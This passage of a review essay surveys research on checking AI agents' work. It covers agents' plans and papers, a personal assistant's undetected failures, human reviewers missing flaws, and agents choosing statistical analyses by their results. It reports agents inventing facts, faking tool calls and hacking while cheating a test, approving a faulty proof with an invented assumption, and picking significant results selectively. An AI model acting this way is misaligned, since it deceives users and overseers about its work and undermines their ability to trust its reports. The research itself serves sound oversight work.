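Overall, 23.9% of the papers had a plan mismatch. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and most often failed to carry them out. Codex departed from its plans slightly more often than Claude Code, but its papers contradicted the underlying files far less often. An agent can therefore depart from its plan and still report its work accurately, and a check on plans alone would wrongly rank Codex as less honest than Claude Code.

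Ranking the agents by their papers alone was also misleading. An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code the highest average score, 5.45 out of 10, about level with human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewers with access to the code and logs scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower, though the change of reviewers may explain some of the drop. Pairs of researchers judged the mismatches together, so the percentages have no independent check. Newer models have since replaced all three models.

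### One assistant in use for eight weeks

These studies examined agents' work after collecting it, while *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) describes what went unnoticed in a personal assistant as its owner was using it. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, kept notes, and sent summaries to its owner over messaging apps. By the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests, which check small parts of a program, and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour.

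Over eight weeks between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while the automatic checks reported no problem. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. People discovered about 70% of them by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow or missing summary.

In one incident, an invalid character in a web page corrupted a request to a model, and the server returned an error message. A logging mistake then saved that message where the next step expected research findings. Another model call, instructed to look for common themes, turned the error text into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models.) The owner received the analysis as a routine digest. In another incident, a model given a list of recent research papers as background inferred that the owner's project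 must have been released. It announced the release, using a version number from the project's private records.

Both messages contained invented facts that a reader could have found by checking the logs. The input to the first message was an error message, and the input to the second didn't mention a release. The tests passed because each component had done what its programmer intended.

For months, 67 of the checks ran an empty instruction and recorded a pass, because the software looked for each check's code under one label and theirs was stored under another. Wu discovered this by deliberately breaking something that a new check should have caught and seeing the check still pass. Anyone who relies on automatic checks can run the same test.

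Wu also asked whether the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. They could have given partial warning of two incidents but could not have fully caught any. Checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15. Such checks are good at stopping known failures from recurring, but someone has to notice each new kind of failure first.

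Evidence from a single system is enough to show that failures like these happen and can get past thousands of tests, but not how common they are elsewhere. The 70% figure also doesn't fairly compare people with tests, because any failure that a test caught at once was never counted among the 22 incidents. Failures that nobody has noticed are missing too. Wu points out that the owner was unusually attentive. Wu also classified the incidents with help from Claude, which had helped to build the system. Only four of the incidents involved fabricated content. The largest group, eight, came from skipped set-up steps or faulty diagnostic tools.

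### What a full log proves

A complete log can prove whether an agent opened a file, ran a command or received a certain output, which is enough to refute "I read all 240 proofs" or "All tests pass". The agent must not be able to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into agents that hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

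A log with no fabricated entries can also be misread. In the longest of Wu's incidents, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operating system was blocking the diagnostic tools as well, so they returned nothing, and the software recorded this as normal. An empty result can mean that there was nothing to find or that the tool lacked permission to check.

Evidence that an agent read a file doesn't show that it used the contents. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step with the stronger condition that the standard argument uses, then approved the proof. The log correctly recorded that the model had read the file. The condition in its report was an invented assumption, which could be found only by comparing the report with the text of the proof.

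Comparing a report with the log doesn't show whether the agent's premises are true. Suppose the warehouse agent honestly reports that it could not open the stock file and assumed 4 crates per shelf. A tool like FaithDetector should pass the report because every claim matches the log, even if the shelves hold 5. The same would happen if the agent had found the file and reported the 4 listed there, but that figure was outdated.

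## People asked to find the flaws in plans and analyses

An outdated stock figure of 4 crates can pass a check of the agent's report against its log, but a warehouse manager who knows that the shelves hold 5 could correct it immediately. Whether a human reviewer catches the error depends on their expertise, information and time. Someone who can't read code may never discover that the program contains a 4. A programmer from another company can read the line but doesn't know the actual stock. The manager may understand the code and know the stock, but have only ten minutes to review a script of several hundred lines. A plain-language explanation would help the non-programmer, a note of where the 4 came from would help the programmer, and a shorter list of things to check would help the manager.

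### Reviewers with a warning and a bonus

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month, but had no professional experience of programming or data science. They did not need to read code. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, wrote and ran code for eight tasks on 27 weeks of data from a fictional TV company, then described its methods and results in ordinary language. The researchers corrected these descriptions by hand where necessary, so the participants had a more accurate description of the code than most users get.

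Participants also had good reason to look for errors. A highlighted note with every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

Four of the flaws show what they were up against:

| Request | Flaw in the analysis | Knowledge that would reveal it |
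|---|---|---|
| Choose the model that best predicts sales | Gives the prediction error in a form that is hard to interpret | Statistics or general critical thinking |
| Find the settings that maximize sales | Chooses a value for the competition's online advertising too | Marketing |
| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tries only $1,000 | Statistics or general critical thinking |
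| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Leaves out holidays | Marketing |

The second analysis rests on the invented assumption that a company can set its competitors' advertising. The third assumes that a single price can represent the whole range.

Virk and Liu called a flaw safety-critical if overlooking it could lead to a poor decision. Participants did not find any flaw consistently. Many flaws were found by only one participant, and some safety-critical ones by none.

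The participants were better at spotting faulty logic in the description than at noticing what it left out. Most didn't notice that the holidays were missing, although seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge. Nobody named a variable that the AI should have added to help predict sales. Every sentence in a description of an incomplete analysis can be accurate, so the reader has to think of the missing item unaided.

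They also all missed a restriction that the AI had added. The request was to adjust prices, advertising and so on "within reasonable ranges", and the AI kept each one within its past range, so it could never recommend spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. The reviewers didn't need statistics to question this. The restriction is much like the limit of 60 ferns in the trader's program, except that these reviewers had a description of the method.

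Missing expertise explains some of the failures. One participant said the AI should use more of the data to test a model than to build it, which is the reverse of normal practice. But about 72% of the flaws participants identified involved technical content, so people without training could sometimes criticize a technical method. Missing expertise also does not explain why a marketing professional would overlook holidays. Virk and Liu think the difficulty is in applying familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting.

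Some of the descriptions also lacked information. In the first task in the table, the AI reported that its chosen model had a mean squared error of about 133,936,095. The square root, about 11,600, is a typical error in units of sales, but readers can't judge whether that is large or small without knowing the usual level of sales. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". A chart of predicted against actual sales would have helped this reader more than an explanation of the statistics.

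### One price, three layouts

For a second survey, Virk and Liu recruited 18 people by the same criteria and generated new AI responses. They suspected that readers overlook decisions buried in paragraphs, so they broke each description into separate steps. They also suspected that readers accept a decision because they cannot think of another, so half of the descriptions offered two alternatives for every step. Each participant reviewed four descriptions of each kind, so each task received nine reviews with alternatives and nine without.

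Separate steps clearly seemed to help with only one flaw, the analysis that tried only one price. In the first survey, 5 of 10 people had noticed it in ordinary paragraphs. With separate steps, 8 of 9 did. With alternatives added, only 4 of 9 did, perhaps because the extra text distracted them from a simple mistake.

These differences could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives about a 13% chance of a gap at least as large as the one between 8 of 9 and 4 of 9 if the alternatives made no difference. For 8 of 9 against 5 of 10, the chance is about 14%, and those two groups also read different AI responses. The price flaw also stands out among dozens of flaws, and with that many, one is likely to show a large difference by chance. On four of the other tasks, people who saw alternatives found more flaws, but those flaws had little to do with the alternatives.

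The surveys better support the simpler conclusion that one such reader is not a dependable check. If all ten people miss a flaw chosen in advance, the true detection rate among similar readers is below 26%, with 95% confidence. The limit is somewhat higher for a flaw chosen afterwards because everyone missed it. Even at 26%, three people reviewing separately would all miss the flaw about 41% of the time. The participants worked with a fictional company's data, and Virk and Liu note that people might catch more errors in their own jobs, where they would know, for instance, what normal sales look like.

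### Looking for the assumptions in a plan

A reviewer who is warned only that something may be wrong still doesn't know where to look. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested more specific instructions on 214 people who reviewed AI plans and the drafts based on them. The five tasks all involved writing, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. GPT-4o had produced the plans and drafts in advance. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), and each draft followed its plan, including any error.

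Participants first judged whether the work was ready to use. They then did one of four things before judging it again and writing feedback:

| Condition | People | Activity between the two judgements |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Click a button to proceed |
| Assumptions | 45 | Pick at least one step of the plan and identify what the AI assumed there |
| What-if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed |
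| Both | 59 | The assumptions activity, then the what-if activity |

Ghosh and colleagues counted it as overreliance when someone accepted faulty work without recognizing the error. Overreliance was least common in the assumptions group and most common in the what-if group. The difference had an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.19, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one. With groups of these sizes, that means a gap of at most 19 percentage points. The assumptions group also judged more of the work correctly across all five tasks than the what-if group (V = 0.12).

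The other differences in overreliance, including the one between the assumptions group and the group with no prompt, were not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one question works better than another, but weaker evidence that asking about assumptions works better than asking nothing.

An appendix makes the comparison with the no-prompt group harder to interpret. It reports accuracy after a statistical adjustment for differences between people and tasks: 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group given both prompts, 52% for the no-prompt group and 58% for the what-if group. This reverses the order of the main results. The adjusted accuracy is also higher on faulty tasks than on error-free ones, again the opposite of the main results. The paper does not resolve the contradiction. The most likely explanation is that the appendix labels error rates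 as accuracy, in which case the assumptions group was right 67% of the time and the no-prompt group 48%. If the labels are correct, looking for assumptions made people's judgements worse.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to what reduced overreliance. They rated the combination of both prompts as significantly more helpful than either prompt alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. The abstract reports that users found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but that difference was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people, more preferred the assumptions prompt.

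One of those interviewees had skimmed a draft without knowing where to begin. When the prompt pointed to a single step, this person realized that the plan depended on information the task had not supplied. The participants had some help, though, because GPT-4o, which had also written the plan, wrote multiple-choice options for each step, made up of the assumptions behind it and one distractor. They were partly choosing from a list, like a developer reading the output of AssumptionMiner.

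The results may not carry over to code. A reviewer can check a summary of a news article against the article, but has nothing to check the 4 in the crates program against.

A smaller experiment did use data analysis. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024), 18 people tried an ordinary chat tool and two tools that showed the AI's assumptions as editable text. People felt more in control with the editable assumptions and found it easier to verify and correct the work, but they completed no more tasks successfully than with the chat tool and took about as long.

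Users do correct assumptions when they notice them. In an earlier study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 15 people who regularly analysed data sent 301 prompts to an AI tool, and 36 of those prompts corrected something the AI had assumed.

### Analysts who could open the tables

Trained analysts with access to the data have an advantage over the marketing professionals. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 analysts at a large software company check analyses by an early OpenAI tool. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error that the tool had made on its own. Participants could read the tool's explanation and code, and could sort and filter the tables from every stage of the work. The researchers also explained the purpose of each analysis and put participants under little time pressure.

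In 41 of 52 reviews, the analysts began by working out what the AI had done. They often turned to the data once something looked wrong. One task was to find the five top-rated Nivea products, and the AI had left out everything under the separate brand name "Nivea Men". An analyst suspected this, filtered the original table by brand and looked at individual products. The AI's filter would have passed RADAR's rule for text values, because "Nivea" does occur in the column.

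Analysts caught other errors using general knowledge. One saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Another thought 2,800 flights in a day seemed too many, and went back to the procedure to find out why. Neither had to read Python to spot the problem. Several participants who did not know Python followed the code by comparing it with database queries they could write themselves.

Some checks failed because they were not independent of the work under review, like a software test whose expected output comes from the program it tests. In one task, the company wanted to know how many different products customers had returned, but the AI counted the units returned. One analyst used the AI's explanation and code to help work out the expected figure from the original data, got the same wrong figure, and approved the AI's answer.

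Gu and colleagues also saw that analysts often noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. For example, the AI wrote that it assumed a column called "2021" in a hotel dataset held each hotel's rank that year. The column was actually a flag, and two analysts caught the mistake from the AI's description. The amount of explanation varied from task to task for other reasons, so the study cannot show that the stated assumptions caused the faster detection.

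The study also doesn't give a detection rate. Analysts raised at least one possible issue in 34 of the 52 reviews, and 39 of the reviews involved a faulty analysis, but some of the suspicions may have been mistaken. The questions also had fairly definite answers, whereas in larger statistical analyses experts can approve several approaches that lead to conflicting conclusions.

### The shortcuts that developers take

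People have less time in ordinary software work. In July and August 2025, before the current generation of agents, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

They did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They set limits on what it could do, drafted plans with it and divided large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the result, relying on four shortcuts.

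One developer who judged an agent's work by its plan saw no need to follow what the agent did between the plan and the result. But agents do not carry out every step they plan, so approving a plan is not the same as approving the code. Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One thought that people could stop reading the code if the tests fully captured what was wanted, but insisted that humans would have to review those tests and take full responsibility for them. Without that review, the tests may contain the same false assumption as the code.

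A third shortcut was to skim. Developers glanced over lists of functions or the agent's summary of its changes and looked for anything out of place, which is unlikely to reveal a plausible but invented number inside a function. The fourth was to trust the agent in areas they did not know. One developer with about a month's experience of the programming language Go released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and thinking the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

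Lack of expertise and lack of time made each other worse. Developers said they understood the agent's code less well than their own, so it took longer to review, and there was much more of it. After each repair they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. Developers still reviewed code carefully when the stakes justified it. One whose code fed into a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would base decisions on that developer's knowledge of how it worked.

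Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Their interviews cannot show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

### More lookups, more errors found

To measure what extra checking achieves, an experimenter has to plant errors and control how much checking is done. Lijo (2026) did this in *Counting the Bandages*, using an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, instead of a person. The reviewer received short briefs, each containing nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. A faulty brief had one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' official filings, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure.

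With 25 faulty briefs at each level of effort, the reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first lookup helped so much because the reviewer picked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by choosing at random. Errors that left a visible clue were easiest to find. When a figure came from the wrong company, the same number appeared twice in the brief. Across the levels with at least one lookup, the reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44–67% of the other kinds.

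Lijo also works out how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose the chance of missing an error after *V* minutes of checking is e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. A draft contains an error with probability *q*, repairing it costs *R* minutes, and letting it through costs *c* minutes later on. Another minute of checking pays for itself as long as

*q* e^(−*V*/κ) > κ/(*c* − *R*)

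The left side is the chance that an undetected error remains. If κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error loses 600, a sensible reviewer stops when that chance has fallen to 5/590, or about 0.85%. Reaching that point takes 12.3 minutes for drafts that are wrong 10% of the time and 4.3 minutes for drafts that are wrong 2% of the time. In this model, a more accurate AI saves the reviewer time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through until its error rate drops below 0.85%.

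The formula assumes that the reviewer knows *q*. In a second experiment, 30% of the briefs were wrong. When the model reviewing them had this rate, it used lookups on all 40 briefs and no errors got through. When Lijo told it that only 3% were wrong, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. An instruction to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so the failures came entirely from not looking.

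These results come from one model whose instructions specified the costs of checking and of errors, and they do not show how people behave. Lijo points to a similar pattern in an experiment that gave management consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and 70.6% were right, while those who also had some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and 60.0% were right. The consultants who used GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment.

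The reviewer's perfect score with nine lookups also depended on the filings containing the true value of every figure in the briefs. More lookups would not settle a number that is in none of the files, such as how many crates are on a shelf.

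## Analyses that pass review and reach opposite conclusions

Even when every figure in an analysis matches its source, the conclusion can depend on choices that the source files don't determine. For example, an analyst studying whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes can measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad (the stock) or as net arrivals each year (the flow). The analyst also has to decide which countries to include and which differences between people to adjust for. Competent researchers choose differently, and a reviewer could accept any of their choices.

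In July 2026, Miao, Pritchard and Zou reported an experiment in which AI agents received the same data but different beliefs.

### Forty agents on each question

The experiment covered four questions: immigration and support for welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body mass index. The immigration data came from about 152,000 people in 46 countries, surveyed between 1985 and 2016.

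For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing personas, or characters for the model to adopt. One immigration persona wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other wanted looser laws and believed that it does not. The researchers gave each persona to 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 160 agents.

Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models per round, and could see the results of earlier rounds. It was instructed to vary seven kinds of choice, such as the outcome, the measure of immigration, the sample and the control variables. At the end, it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding.

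Of the 20 reports on immigration from each side, 17 later passed a methodological review. Among those that passed, 12 reports from anti-immigration agents found that immigration had a significant negative effect on support for welfare, and 9 from pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. A result is significant, by the usual convention, if its *p*-value is 0.05 or less. The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.

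None of the personas included an instruction to look for a particular conclusion, and all of them required rigorous analysis. But the instructions for every round began with "Recall your perspective on this research question", so the agents received ten reminders of what they were supposed to believe. An agent whose user mentions an opinion only once might behave differently.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removes any real relationship on average. The two groups still reached different results. A valid test at the 5% level gives a false positive in about five of every 100 models, split between the two directions, so an agent that tries 100 models will often find a significant result for either side.

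### Which models they tried and which one they reported

The agents could diverge by trying different models or by reporting different ones from similar sets. Miao and colleagues separated these by measuring the gap between the two groups' average estimates at three points:

exploration = gap in round 10 − gap in round 1

selection = gap between the final reports − gap in round 10

Exploration and selection both contributed to the divergence. If, for example, the gap were 1 point in the first round, 3 in the tenth and 7 between the final reports, exploration would account for 2 points and selection for 4. This split is rough because an agent could report a model from any round.

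The measure of immigration affected the results most. With other choices held equal, models using stocks had about a ninth of the odds of a positive estimate, while those using flows had about five times the odds. The pro-immigration agents' odds of using flows were 2.2 times those of the anti-immigration agents. So even before choosing what to report, each group more often ran models that were likely to support its view.

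### Newer models ignored the persona

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reran the immigration experiment with the same prompts. They first had to rebuild the distributed data file, which assigned some respondents to the wrong country. They suspect the error arose when the original team packaged the data for sharing. The results were similar with either file.

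The original finding replicated with Claude Sonnet 4.6. After review, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant effects in the direction of their persona. No agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did. The finding therefore seems sound for the model that produced it, but it does not predict well how current models behave.

Newer agents still choose analyses by their results. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything, and asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would give a significant result in about 5% of trials. GPT-6-Luna reported one in 97 of 99 trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

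In another test, GPT-6-Luna received the immigration data and a request from a pro-immigration think tank for the most compelling finding in the data. It ran the same regression on six welfare questions and chose support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". The think tank presumably didn't want a negative estimate, so the agent chose the result for its strength rather than to suit the client's politics.

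### Reviewing one model out of a hundred

In the original experiment, an agent repaired statistical errors in each report's code. GPT-5.4, a model from a different company, then judged whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses.

Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics applied the same standard to 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. A majority passed 31 of them. But the reviewers often disagreed with each other, with an AC1 of 0.30. AC1 is a measure of agreement that, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For pass-or-fail verdicts,

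AC1 = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), where *C* = 2π(1 − π)

Here *A* is how often two reviewers of the same analysis agree, and π is the overall share of passes. Statisticians often prefer AC1 when one verdict is much more common than the other, because kappa can then be very low even though reviewers mostly agree. If 70% of verdicts are passes, *C* is 0.42, and an AC1 of 0.30 means two reviewers agree about 59% of the time. Given the 31 majority passes, all three reviewers can have agreed on only 15 to 18 of the 40 analyses. Most of the analyses were therefore defensible to some reviewers, but another panel might well have passed a different set.

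Better reviewers would not have solved the main problem, because the evidence of selective reporting is in how the chosen model compares with the other 99, and the reviewers received a summary of only the chosen one. The agent's final script would not have helped, since the agent was instructed to leave out every other model. The marketing professionals who overlooked the missing holidays could have thought of holidays themselves, but reviewers can't use expertise to learn the results of models that a report omits. The reviewers' instructions also included the line "Choosing differently is not a problem", which is reasonable when the task is to find mistakes. One reviewer could therefore correctly accept a negative estimate based on stocks while another correctly accepted a positive estimate based on flows.

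A reviewer with the full record has a better chance of catching these analyses. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had an AI auditor read the complete transcripts of 4,946 analyses by four earlier models. It rejected 53–57% of the runs in which the persona told the agent to seek confirmation, compared with 21–23% of the others. Conclusions still shifted with the persona among the runs it approved. Personas that only described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference, which also suggests that the strength of the effect depends on the instructions.

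Grading an analysis may also reveal more than simply passing or failing it. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, by Borjas and Breznau, examined human teams that analysed the immigration question and found that peers gave lower scores to the methods of teams with strong views for or against immigration.

### When a defensible choice leads to a false claim

Measuring immigration by stocks is a design choice. If the report doesn't mention it, the choice is an unstated assumption rather than a silent error, because the estimate still correctly answers one version of the question.

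Written reports fairly commonly omit decisions made in the analysis code. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code with the reports for 204 agent analyses and 19 human analyses of the same dataset, which was used to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. About 7–9% of the decisions in the code did not appear in the report.

The calculation of a *p*-value assumes that the analyst did not choose the test because of its result. If an agent ran 100 models and picked one for its low *p*-value, the reported value rests on an invented assumption, which a reviewer can disprove from the log. If the report doesn't disclose the search, the overstated evidence is a silent error, even when every line of code is correct.

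A mild preference is enough to cause this. Gunsilius and colleagues give an example in which an agent has two possible analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is that analysis's own *p*-value. With no real effect, the chance that a reported first analysis has *p* ≤ 0.05 is

2 × 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0975

The false-positive rate has almost doubled, though the agent never searched for a significant result and often reports the other analysis instead.

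Agents disclose some of their searching. In the simulated trials, most of the models usually calculated a correction for the number of tests they had run, but the corrected figure appeared in the opening of the report for only 7–25% of the significant findings, depending on the model. The number of tests is also an unreliable basis for a correction. When GPT-6.1-Sol analysed parts of another dataset, its count of its own tests ranged from 6 to 194.

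### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose reporting an *m-value* (short for multiverse value) beside the *p*-value. It is the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data, drawn at random, gives a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. The *m-value* reflects how the result would vary with the choice of analysis, while the *p*-value reflects how it would vary with new data under a fixed analysis.

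Suppose someone reports a large negative effect, and 3 of 100 plausible analyses give a claim at least as extreme. The m-value is 0.03, so the report is unusual for this dataset and question. That is the count for a claim whose direction the researcher fixed in advance. Otherwise, the standard version doubles the smaller tail:

*m* = 2 × min(share of analyses at or below the reported value, share at or above it)

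If three of the 100 analyses fall at or below the reported value, the m-value is 0.06. Its standard error is about 0.034 if the analyses are independent draws, which is too large to reliably distinguish an m-value of 0.06 from one of 0.03.

To get a larger sample, the researchers used a method they call the Agentic Bootstrap. They added 20 agents with a neutral persona to the 40 with opposing ones and kept all of the roughly 6,000 models the 60 agents fitted. After the AI review, 4,392 remained. The sample cost about $100. Models from the same agent tend to resemble each other, so the researchers resampled whole runs to estimate the uncertainty.

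Miao and colleagues then compared 897 models from 42 human teams with this sample. If the human models were typical draws from it, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. They interpret the excess as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

Weaker statistics in the human teams' analyses could explain part of the difference between their results and the agents'. The comparison used *z*-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors). An analyst who treats 150,000 respondents as independent, although the immigration figures vary only between about 107 country-years, gets standard errors that are too small and *z*-statistics that are too large. The agents' models had been through a review that corrects such errors, while the human *z*-statistics came from figures the teams reported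 themselves. One human model had a *z* of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. It could be extreme because its team selected it or because of how the team calculated the standard error.

### Who decides which analyses are plausible

The m-value depends on which analyses count as plausible. Here, an AI reviewer decided which to admit, using a standard on which trained statisticians often disagreed. The m-value also depends on the mix of personas. Suppose a new persona adds 50 analyses to the original 100, and 15 of the new ones are at least as extreme as the reported claim. The m-value rises from 0.03 (3 in 100) to 0.12 (18 in 150), though neither the data nor the report has changed. Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value has meaning only relative to a declared set of analyses.

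A bias that all the sampling agents share is harder to notice. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave agents identical numbers in scenarios from medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. The agents more often reached a positive conclusion when it matched something they already considered likely, and this influence was not visible in the record of their decisions. If every sampling agent has the same bias, a report that shares it falls in the middle of their results and gets a high m-value. A better analysis that avoids the bias may look extreme.

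Opposing personas are meant to make the sample more varied, but they can't when a model doesn't respond to them. Miao and colleagues also rebuilt the sample with GPT-5.4 and found that 93% of the human models stayed on the same side of the 0.05 line. This is some reassurance that the results don't depend much on which AI model is used, though GPT-5.4 may share some of Claude's biases.

A typical result can also be a selected one. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value for the think tank's finding from 811 analyses by 60 agents. It was 0.23, which is unremarkable. They then used their own method, which reruns the agent on random parts of the data and checks whether it prefers its original analysis when that analysis looks good. The correction is

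corrected *p* = *p* × (chance of choosing the analysis when its *p*-value is this low or lower / overall chance of choosing it)

The agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 reruns where its *p*-value was at least as low as the original, and in 32 of 500 where it was higher. The ratio in the formula was 2.42, which raised the *p*-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The finding remained significant, but the evidence was weaker than the agent had reported.

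This method works without a list of plausible analyses, but it requires an agent that someone can rerun, so it cannot test a paper that people wrote. It also relies on the agent implementing and describing its analysis correctly, so an invented number in the code would go unnoticed.

### Fixing the choices in advance

In *preregistration*, a researcher publishes the analysis plan before seeing the data, so the results cannot influence the choice of test. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations with a real effect on employment, a test specified in advance detected the smaller of two effects 79% of the time, compared with 49% for the agents' own choices after correction. But the advance test targeted the outcome that really changed, and a researcher may not know which outcome to pick. Preregistration also does not show whether another defensible plan would have produced the opposite result.

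In a *multiverse analysis*, the researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every combination and publishes the spread of results. For example, three outcomes, two measures of immigration and four sets of control variables make 24 analyses. Readers can see the list and object to an entry, which is harder with thousands of models from the Agentic Bootstrap.

In the analyses of the referee data that Balaji and colleagues examined, a fixed list of categories missed a third of the 1,120 decisions extracted from the agents' work. When they mapped the choices from the code instead, they found 317, of which 17 were both common and contested. They also cite the opposite worry, that a multiverse without a justification for each alternative becomes a "black hole" of arbitrary analyses.

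Two projects from November 2026 have agents list the alternative analyses, but use the main safeguard of preregistration. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers 324 papers, an agent fixes the list before any agent estimates one of the alternatives. The agents that rebuild the data are not allowed to test the effect in question. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a similar system, in which no agent checks its own work. These rules stop an agent from shaping the list to suit the results, but it can still overlook an option.

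A multiverse analysis has also cast doubt on the human benchmark in the original experiment. Miao and colleagues calculated that their agents reproduced 72% of the gap between pro- and anti-immigration researchers reported in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), which studied 158 researchers in 71 teams. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) argues that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the pattern, and that the effect is no longer significant once those estimates are restored. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism and point out that their paper had acknowledged its small sample.

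*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports 84 versions of the analysis. The effect is positive and significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. The other 81 results make the 72% hard to interpret, because it measures the agents against a human gap that may not exist. They do not prove that the human gap is zero, because they all reuse the same small set of teams. The gap between the agents does not depend on the outcome of this dispute.
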